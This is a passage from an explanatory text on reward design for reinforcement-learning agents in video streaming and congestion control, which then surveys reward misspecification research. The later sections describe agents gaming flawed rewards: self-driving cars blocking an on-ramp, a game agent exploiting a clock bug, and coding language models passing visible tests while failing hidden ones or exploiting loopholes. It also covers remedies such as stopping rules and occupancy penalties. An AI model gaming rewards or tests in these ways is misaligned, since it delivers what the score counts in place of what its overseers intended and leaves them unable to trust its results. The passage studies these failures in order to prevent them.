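The treatment of changes is different too. Pensieve's formula penalises a rise as much as a fall, while Comyco's slightly rewards a rise. Compare five pieces at a VMAF of 70 followed by five at 90 with the same pieces in the opposite order. Pensieve's form of the formula gives both sessions the same score. Comyco's gives the first about 6 extra points and takes about 21 from the second, and that gap of 27 is almost the price of a one-second stall. (An agent can't exploit the bonus by going up and down repeatedly, because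 each fall costs more than the matching rise earns.)

Someone must choose the terms before regression can set their weights, and the ratings come from a particular set of clips and raters. Fitting a formula to those ratings does not establish how well it predicts the ratings of other sessions.

### When a stall comes and what it interrupts

The linear formula adds up the stall time and ignores everything else about the stalls. In *SENSEI*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters. They made several copies of a 25-second football clip at the highest quality, each with a one-second stall at a different point, and asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to rate them from 1 to 5. The linear formula scores all the copies identically because they have the same bitrates and total stall time. But the best mean rating, for a stall at the 10th second, was more than 40% higher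 than the worst, for a stall that interrupted a goal at the 15th second.

To see whether football was a special case, Zhang and colleagues used 16 videos, including sports, films and scenery, and three kinds of fault: a one-second stall, a four-second stall, and a four-second drop from 3 to 0.3 megabits per second. This gave 48 sets of copies, and the copies within each set differed only in where the fault came. In 21 of the 48 sets, the best rating was more than 40.1% higher than the worst. The order of the ratings was also similar for all three faults, which suggests that some moments matter more to viewers whatever the fault.

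Zhang and colleagues found that two existing automatic methods misidentified those moments. VMAF gives lower scores when the bitrate drops during visually complex frames, and the model LSTM-QoE treats stalls as worse during scenes with a lot of movement. For the football clip, both predicted that a fault would hurt most during normal play, which has more movement than the goal. The researchers think attention explains the mismatch. Viewers in their study were more sensitive to faults when tension had built up in the story or when they needed information, such as a change on the scoreboard, and less sensitive during scenic transitions. A measure based on pixels doesn't directly capture these changes in attention.

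Their system, Sensei, therefore asks people about each video separately. Crowd workers rate copies of a video with faults in different places, and the system uses the ratings to compute a weight for each piece of the video. The player receives these weights with the list of available bitrates, so it can protect the picture at an important moment by lowering the bitrate early, or even pausing playback while the buffer still has video in it. Zhang and colleagues report that Sensei improves QoE by an average of 15.1% over existing algorithms and costs $31.40 per minute of video rated. In effect, it adds the importance of the scene to the state, as with the context-dependent weights in the offloading example. The method suits recorded video best, since raters have to watch it before the audience does.

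The linear formula also penalizes one 3-second stall and three 1-second stalls equally, whether the three come within ten seconds or are spread over an hour. If people become more irritated with each interruption, a cluster should get a larger penalty. LSTM-QoE includes a memory of earlier faults for this kind of reason. A reward for an ABR agent could do the same, but the state would have to record recent stalls, and the designer would have to decide how quickly viewers forgive them.

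### Facebook's search for weights

ABRL, Mao's later system for Facebook, has a reward with five adjustable numbers. For a piece with bitrate b and stall time d, it is

r = w₁ × bᵛ − w₂ × dᵘ + w₃ × (1 if there was a stall, 0 if not)

The exponents v and u are also adjustable. An exponent v below 1 makes extra bitrate worth less as the bitrate rises, much as the logarithm does. If u is 0.5, the stall term totals 2w₂ for one four-second stall and 4w₂ for four one-second stalls. If u is 2, the penalty for the single long stall is four times the total for the short ones. A negative w₃ adds a fixed penalty for every piece that stalls. The formula has no term for changes in bitrate.

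Mao and colleagues write that the formula's three weights and two exponents "cannot be predetermined". Their goal was to beat Facebook's existing algorithm on every measure, with higher bitrate, less stall time and fewer stalls. That goal doesn't determine the weights, because it leaves open how much bitrate to give up to avoid one second of stalling.

They searched for the weights instead. Each trial starts with a choice of the five numbers. The system trains an agent on the resulting reward until it stops improving, runs the agent on recorded sessions that it hasn't seen, and measures the average video quality and the stall rate. The search then looks for the weights that solve this problem:

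maximise quality, subject to (stall rate) / (stall rate of the existing algorithm) ≤ C

Because each trial requires a full training run, trying every combination would take too long. Mao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the quality and stall rate for untried weights, and how uncertain each prediction is. The search used these predictions to pick weights that were likely to improve quality without raising stall time by more than 5%, then updated the model with the results. It started with 64 random sets of weights, and within three further rounds it had found roughly the best combinations, where any further gain in quality meant more stalls. More of the sets it tried improved quality than reduced stalls, but a few did both.

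For the live test, Mao and colleagues deployed policies from the group with the largest reduction in stalls. They first replaced each neural network with a linear rule based on predicted bandwidth and the buffer, so that engineers could check it. In simulation, this raised the average stall rate by 0.8% and lowered quality by 0.6%. The test lasted a week and covered more than 30 million sessions. Compared with the existing algorithm, ABRL raised average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%, and people watched for 0.2% longer. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the gains were 5.9% in bitrate and 2.4% in stalls.

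The choice of weights matters little when a new policy improves both measures. If the average bitrate goes up and the average stall time goes down, a linear formula without a switching term scores the new policy higher for every positive μ. A logarithmic formula might still score the old policy higher, because a large bitrate increase for people with fast connections can raise the average even if bitrate falls for people with slow ones. The results for slow connections make that less likely here.

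Once bitrate can't increase without causing more stalls, someone still has to decide how many stalls are acceptable. The search replaces a choice of weights with a choice of constraints on technical measures. A policy with 1% more quality and 4% more stalling passes if the limit is 5% more stall time but fails if it is 2%, and nothing in the procedure tests whether viewers would accept that exchange. The limit is also relative to an existing algorithm, whose balance between bitrate and stalls came from earlier tuning by engineers. Mao and colleagues say that engineers can choose among the policies the search finds according to their objectives, so the final decision is still a human judgement about what viewers want.

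A constraint such as "no more than 5% above today's stall rate" is still much easier to discuss, and to check against live data, than a value for w₂. It also lets the designer limit an average over all sessions, which a reward function may be unable to express. ABRL can do this because it applies the limit outside the reward, in the search that chooses the weights.

### Weights that change within a session

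In the examples so far, the right weights have been unknown but fixed for a given viewer and scene. In congestion control, the best weights on technical measures change every few seconds, even when the goal stays the same.

A congestion control algorithm decides how fast a server sends data into the network. Sending faster uses more of the connection's capacity, but if the server sends more than the network can carry, packets wait in a queue and some get lost. The algorithm therefore has to trade throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, against latency (delay) and loss. Xia and colleagues use a typical reward for this task, which adds up throughput, latency and loss rate with a fixed weight on each.

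*Mortise* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best trade-off depends on the state of the network. When bandwidth is scarce, a little more of it improves a video's picture a great deal, so the server should send aggressively, but when bandwidth is plentiful, more of it hardly improves the picture and it is better to keep the queue short. Volatility also matters, because a server can safely send at close to the average available rate on a steady connection, while the same rate on an unsteady one causes long queues whenever the bandwidth drops. In the paper's measurements, network conditions mostly stayed the same for only 5 to 60 seconds at a time, and bandwidth often changed by more than half from one period to the next.

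File downloads show the effect most clearly, because there the goal is simple. Ignoring lost packets, a file of R megabits takes R/T + D seconds to arrive, where T is the throughput in megabits per second and D is the delay in seconds. A small increase in throughput, ΔT, saves about (R/T²) × ΔT seconds. To make up for one extra second of delay, throughput therefore has to rise at a rate of

λ = T²/R

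For a file of 8 megabits and a throughput of 2 megabits per second, λ is 0.5, so a rise of 0.005 megabits per second makes up for 10 milliseconds of delay. At 20 megabits per second, λ is 50, and making up for the same delay takes a rise of 0.5 megabits per second. The user wants the file quickly in both cases, but the relative weight on delay is a hundred times larger in the second. A single download may pass through both conditions, and a reward with fixed weights on throughput and delay can be right for one and badly wrong for the other.

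In the video formula that Shen and colleagues use, λ changes even more sharply. As long as the next piece will arrive before the buffer runs out, a little more delay does no harm and λ is zero. Once the download takes longer than the buffer lasts, every extra moment of delay adds to a stall, and λ jumps to about 0.7 for a 12-megabit piece at 3 megabits per second.

Their system, Mortise, recalculates λ as conditions change. It measures the trade-off the congestion control algorithm is making, compares it with λ, and adjusts the algorithm's settings to bring the two closer. In live tests across 128 cities over more than three months, Mortise raised average QoE on wireless connections by 11% to 73% for file downloads and by 20% to 167% for video, depending on the algorithm it replaced. Shen and colleagues calculated QoE with formulas they chose, rather than from users' ratings.

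Mortise can work out the weights on throughput and delay because it starts from a formula for the outcome. For a file, that outcome is the time it takes to arrive, which plausibly covers most of what the user cares about. For video, the formula is again the logarithmic one, without the penalty for changes in quality, and someone still has to set the penalty for stalls. Shen and colleagues write that they "empirically set" it to 2.66, the value used in Pensieve's logarithmic version. Mortise adjusts the balance between throughput and delay many times in a session without changing the balance between picture quality and stalls.

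## Kinds of reward error and what optimisation does to them

A stall penalty of the wrong size and a quality score based on bitrate are both errors in a video reward, but they are different kinds of error, and some kinds do much more harm than others once an agent optimises the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use road traffic to explain wrong weights, wrong measures and narrow scope. Other researchers have studied omitted factors and means rewarded as ends, and traffic can illustrate those too:

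- Wrong weights: a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, because acceleration adds to carbon emissions. The reward covers both but counts acceleration too little.
- A wrong measure of the right thing: the city wants less congestion, and the reward counts average speed instead of commute time.
- Too narrow a scope: the city measures speed only on highways, so an agent can raise the score by pushing congestion onto local streets.
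- An omitted factor: the city cares about emissions, but the reward has no term for them.
- A means rewarded as an end: cars reach their destinations by passing junctions, so the designer adds a bonus for each junction. An agent may then drive around the block forever.

These kinds of error overlap, because an omitted factor has a weight of zero and a narrow scope gives a factor zero weight in some places. But they need different repairs. A designer who has set a wrong weight knows that the factor matters and can look for a better number, while one who has left a factor out may not know that anything is missing.

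### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of what such errors do. They were looking for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that scores badly on the intended objective. They used four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars that share a highway with simulated human drivers.
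- In the epidemic simulator, the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules each day, for a population based on data from Austin, Texas.
- In the blood glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin every five minutes to a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game *Riverraid*, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

For each simulator, they wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended objective, and proxy rewards that each contained a deliberate error. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards.

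| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
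| Epidemic | Too small a weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too small a weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Survival with little shooting instead of points | Measure | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

(Pan and colleagues file the missing political cost under wrong measures, but by the definitions above it is an omission.)

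Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward. These included only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but four of the five with other errors. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, and a larger error in the weights might have done more harm. Still, the pattern fits the theory of omitted factors described below.

Pan and colleagues varied how strongly the agents optimised, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and, for the five harmful proxies, less true reward. The researchers also tested three other kinds of capability. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agent better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In *Riverraid*, longer training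 on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though this proxy isn't one of the five.

That rise and fall is called over-optimisation. The agent keeps optimising the proxy past the point where the intended objective starts to fall.

In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. In the clearest example, the proxy reward is average speed. Smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge from an on-ramp, which slows the highway a little. Larger networks stop the cars on the ramp permanently. With 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, the average speed is 20 metres per second if everyone merges and drives at that speed. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, even though the two ramp cars never finish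 their commutes.

In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it put strict rules in place when the public could see little sign of illness. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes political cost. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement, so whether it is a failure depends on whose objective is treated as the true one.

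The glucose case also depends on whose point of view is taken. The proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford insulin. The researchers put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost went up.

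Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward can fail to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive, and in most cases the correlation stayed high after training. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they report did little better than chance on at least one task. Sudden changes of strategy are therefore hard to predict from earlier results and can be hard to notice when they happen.

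Some agents in *Riverraid* found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, and so earned a high reward for survival. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such bugs in the environment from flawed rewards. The usual remedy is to fix the environment in the first case and change the reward in the second. The boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the rules of the environment together define the task.

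### Whether more capable agents do worse

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless designers took countermeasures. Later research on language models supports the sudden thresholds better than the general trend. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking on coding tasks appeared only above a certain model scale, though it tested this in only one environment.

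*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite of Pan's trend. It gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests on their code. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was therefore smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero.

These results are compatible because "capability" covers both skill at exploiting a flawed reward and skill at the intended task. A larger network in Pan's traffic simulator is better at raising average speed, and blocking the ramp is the best way to do that. A stronger coding model is also better at writing programs that work, which is the intended way to pass the tests. Experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) support this explanation. Models stopped hacking for a while during training and solved problems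 properly, then sometimes went back to hacking. They went back sooner when the experimenters let fewer correct solutions count towards each training step. Easier problems, which made honest success more common, kept one of two models from relapsing at all.

Scale doesn't remove the problem either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and a better reward both reduced hacking, but the best combination, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about scale, because studies that compare models of different sizes usually also compare different training methods and tasks. It does cite a suggestive comparison between two models that differ much more in training than in size. On a test of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero,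 a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

Other researchers have reproduced, in the same simulators, the failures Pan reported. But more capable agents do worse only when their extra capability makes the exploit easier than the intended solution.

### Why an omitted factor is dangerous

Designers leave factors out of reward functions for ordinary reasons. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares reward functions to commercial contracts, which never cover every outcome because people make mistakes, drafting takes effort and some terms are impossible to enforce. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes the same comparison and concludes that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering.

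When a reward leaves out a factor the user values, an agent optimising that reward can move the factor far from where it started, as a small example shows. Suppose a phone has 10 units of some resource to divide between picture quality q and battery life b. The user's true value is √q + √b, so each extra unit of either one adds less value than the last. The reward counts only q. At the start q = 1 and b = 5, which leaves 4 units unused.

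| q | b | True value √q + √b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent first puts the unused units into quality. This takes nothing from the battery, so the true value rises from 3.24 to 4.47, the highest possible. After that, every further unit of quality has to come from the battery. The reward keeps rising, from 5 to 10, while the true value falls to 3.16, below where it started.

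Most of the loss comes at the end. Moving from q = 5 to q = 9 lowers the user's utility by 0.47, and moving from q = 9 to q = 10 lowers it by another 0.84, because each unit of battery matters more when less is left. A designer who tested the system at q = 5, or even at q = 8, would see a clear improvement over the start. The early gain depends on the system starting with unused units. If it had started at q = b = 5, optimising the reward would have harmed the user from the first step.

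Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their model makes several assumptions:

- The true value depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them.
- The attributes share a limited resource, so past some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The proxy rises with the attributes it includes, and it leaves out at least one.
- The agent goes on optimising until it reaches the highest possible proxy reward, or gets as close as it likes.
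- Moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the phone example, are the typical reason.

Under these assumptions, if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough for even one of them, the final true value falls below any given level. This holds regardless of which attributes the designer omits and which algorithm the agent uses. In the phone example, the loss is limited because an empty battery contributes 0, the least it can. If the user valued the battery at the logarithm of b instead of its square root, the loss would have no limit.

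The theorem doesn't apply if the attributes don't compete. If better pictures used no battery power, leaving the battery out of the reward would be harmless. It also assumes that the agent can push the omitted attribute all the way down. In a real phone, the operating system might intervene at 10% battery, which would limit the damage regardless of what the reward included.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system whose true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. They tested every proxy made from two of these four. In each case the true value eventually fell below its starting point, so choosing a different pair would not have avoided the problem.

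In the phone example, giving the battery the wrong weight can do less harm than leaving it out. If the reward is √q + 0.5√b, the battery has half its proper weight, and the agent stops at q = 8 and b = 2. The user loses only 5% of the best possible value. Even at a tenth of the proper weight, the loss is 23% and the user is better off than at the start. The harm is limited because the reward has the right shape, with each unit of battery worth more as the battery runs down. With straight-line terms, such as q + 0.5b, the agent drains the battery completely, as it would if the reward left the battery out.

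### When a proxy can't be exploited

Designers might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe, meaning that nothing the agent does to raise the proxy can ever lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two functions, a pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

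J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies as equal when one is really better, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

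Even the safer proxy fails once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on half the days. This policy is worth 1.5 points a day to the owner but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it is constant and so gives the agent nothing to optimise.

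The condition is this strict because expected return is linear. It equals the reward of each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it, added up over all situations, so a mixture of two policies earns the matching mixture of their returns. Take three policies:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 |

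The two rewards agree that A is better than B and B is better than C. But B beats the coin toss under the true reward, 6 to 5, and loses to it under the proxy, 4 to 5. Even if the proxy return for B were 5.9, the two rewards would disagree about whether B beats some coin that picks A slightly more often. Only a proxy return of 6 rules out every such disagreement. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy has to match the true reward throughout, apart from its scale and starting point. The full proof also covers policies that make a fresh random choice at every step.

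Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because each group still contains a continuous range of policies. But on any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of it. This is why the proxy for two rooms worked for a robot that couldn't randomise. However, a designer needs to know a good deal about the true reward to find such a proxy. If the owner valued the kitchen at 3 points instead of 1, the same proxy would be hackable because it would rank the attic above the kitchen.

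A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find them. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are mostly harmless because the agent has no reason to move towards them. Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee based on the proxy alone, but it doesn't show that typical proxies fail.

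### Stopping before the fall

If over-optimisation does harm only past a certain point, one reply is to stop before that point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study when this works. (Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

They explain over-optimisation with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too, until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy can't pass through the face,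 so it moves along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, and that direction may lower the true return. In the phone example, the face corresponds to the limit of 10 units. The agent can improve quality without making the battery worse until it reaches that limit, but after that it can't.

The same picture explains why the true reward is more likely to fall when the proxy is further from it, and why a fall is more likely late in training. Each time optimisation reaches a new face, its direction changes and the true reward may start to fall.

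Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Because the proxies were random mixtures of two reward functions, this figure isn't an estimate of how often a designer's own proxy would fail. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without being specially constructed, though it didn't occur in most of them.

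Their stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. As training continues, each further change in the policy adds less proxy reward. The rule stops training when the gain becomes so small that some possible true reward within that angle would start to fall. In their experiments, this prevented over-optimisation every time, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule guards against the worst case, so it stops when further training would still increase reward under most of the reward functions within the angle. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the rule may give no protection.

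*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar growing gap between proxy and true reward when rewards are learned from human feedback, so the problem isn't limited to hand-written rewards.

### Staying close to a known policy

Skalse's definition requires a proxy to be safe everywhere, while Laidlaw and colleagues require only that it work for the behaviour the designer had in mind. They start from a base policy, such as a model of human drivers. A proxy is correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

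This definition fits the blocked on-ramp well. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving contain little evidence of what happens when they do. The agent finds this behaviour, for which nobody had checked the proxy. Unlike Skalse's definition, this one ignores small losses that don't take the policy below the base.

The suggested remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference with χ² (chi-squared), which is 0 if the new policy takes the same actions in the same situations equally often. It grows quickly when the new policy spends a lot of time where the base policy spent little. If it spends half its time in situations that made up 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is about 24. They prove that

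true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The result requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the square-root penalty is 0.6, and the true reward must improve by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. If χ² is 24, the proxy gain would have to exceed 2.9 to guarantee one. A large proxy gain is therefore reassuring only if the agent achieved it without changing its behaviour much.

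Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in three of Pan's simulators. For blood glucose they swapped the roles, so that the patient's health was the true reward and cost was the proxy. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better (traffic and glucose are in thousands):

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
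| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All three agents ended far below the base policy without the penalty and improved on it with the penalty. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the penalised agents got about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in the epidemic simulator the figure was only 11%. The epidemic proxy leaves out political cost. Keeping the agent close to the base policy can prevent a disaster, but it can't supply that missing information.

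The penalty applies to the situations the agent reaches, whereas a more common method penalises differences in the actions it takes in each situation. The choice matters because small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, an agent can give slightly less insulin each time, barely changing any single action, and still let the patient's blood sugar drift far from the healthy range. With penalties on actions alone, the glucose agents did slightly worse than the base policy.

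These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real designer can't see. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and propose a more cautious method. They train the agent against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. In Pan's simulators, this agent had better worst-case results than the earlier method while staying competitive on the true reward. They also found that agents trained with the earlier method visited some situations that the base policy never reached, which breaks the condition for the guarantee. This happened because the network for detecting such situations was undertrained, and training it for longer greatly reduced these visits.

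Neither method provides a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept those with the best worst-case return, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose. They say that no principled way of choosing r exists yet. Estimating it properly would require measuring the true reward under the base policy. For a video service, that would mean asking viewers to rate ordinary sessions, which is possible but brings back the work that the formula was supposed to avoid.

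### Means rewarded as ends

The 0.2 bonus that trapped the agent in Murphy's column of cells rewarded a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Leaving takes the agent to the instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step and is useful only because it leads to the terminal state. The agent can stay in the instrumental state or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent straight back to the common state.

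Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time waiting in the common state and 1% in each of the others. Its average reward per step is

0.01 × (100 − 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

This is the best possible policy. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1, as encouragement. This is only a hundredth of the reward for the goal. An agent that always moves on now earns an average of 0.01 × (100 + 1) / 1.02, or about 0.99, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 1 at every step. So the best policy under the new reward is to reach the instrumental state once and stay there. Under the true reward, that policy averages −1, the lowest any policy can get.

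A bonus of 1 can compete with the goal's reward of 100 because the agent can collect the bonus at every step. After collecting the goal's reward, the agent goes back to the common state and waits about 100 steps for the next chance, so that reward averages only about 1 point per step.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this three-state example, using proxies that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning how much future reward the state leads to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent gets stuck in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect, but don't prove, that the same problem arises in any environment that has both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and easily revisited states that give little reward themselves but lead to high rewards.

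In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's agent received points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent, trained on a reward learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for finishing only once, but it keeps collecting the reward for being on the ladder as long as it stays there.

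Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients first practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the reward counts each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist gets the most reward by never asking patients to resist for longer than a minute.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem in the three-state example because staying in the instrumental state earns no bonus. However, the designer has to know that the state is only a means and reward it through shaping from the start.

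## One formula for users who disagree

Each of those experiments compares a proxy with a single true reward. But a service whose users want different things has no single true reward until someone decides how to combine their preferences. For example, the two video sessions tie on the linear scale when the penalty for a second of stalling is 3.33 points. A viewer who would deduct 2 points prefers the sharper session with the stall, and a viewer who would deduct 5 prefers the smooth one. A formula that uses their average, 3.5, ranks the smooth session higher for both viewers.

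"Users disagree" can mean three different things:

- People use the rating scale differently. One viewer rates two sessions 80 and 60, and another rates the same sessions 40 and 20. They agree about which is better, so the designer can rescale their scores or keep only the order.
- People rank sessions differently. Rescaling can't fix this. The system needs either a formula for each user or a rule for settling the disagreement.
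- One person's preferences change with time or circumstances. The formula then needs information about the situation, or the designer needs fresh feedback.

### What the SQoE-IV ratings show

Much of the evidence comes from one public dataset, SQoE-IV. Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*, combined five videos, two encoders, nine recorded network connections, five ABR algorithms and three viewing devices to make 1,350 sessions of about 30 seconds each. They recruited 97 people, assigned each to a phone, a monitor or a large television, and had them rate the 450 sessions for that device on a 100-point scale. This took each person about five and a half hours over three days. Raters also had to press a key at every stall, which helped the researchers to spot people who weren't paying attention. They kept 92 raters, or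 about 31 per session. (Later papers give either 31 or 32.)

People often score the same session very differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, found that the highest and lowest scores were at least 50 points apart for almost every session, and some sessions received scores from 0 to 100. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, though. Duanmu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 17 points, and among 31 people, a gap of four standard deviations between the top and bottom scores is normal. For sessions with a VMAF of 70 and more than a second of stalling, scores ran from 10 to 80, but some of that range may come from differences in the length and timing of the stalls rather than from disagreement between users.

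Some of the spread comes from how people use the scale. One rater's scores started at 0 and another's at 60. But people also rank sessions differently. *Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between each pair of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Most were below 0.2, for ranks as well as scores. When the same person rated the same clips in two sittings, most correlations were above 0.6. Random error alone can't explain the disagreement between raters, because it would make people disagree with themselves just as much.

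That contrast is probably too strong. The repeated clips covered the whole range from bad to good, which makes them easier to rank consistently. The figure of 0.2 is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, where a rater's correlation with the mean opinion score averages 0.67. That average implies a correlation between pairs of raters of about 0.43. If every pair correlated at 0.2, the average would be only about 0.48. Duanmu and colleagues rescaled and realigned the scores first, which may explain some of the gap. People do seem to rank sessions differently, but it is uncertain by how much.

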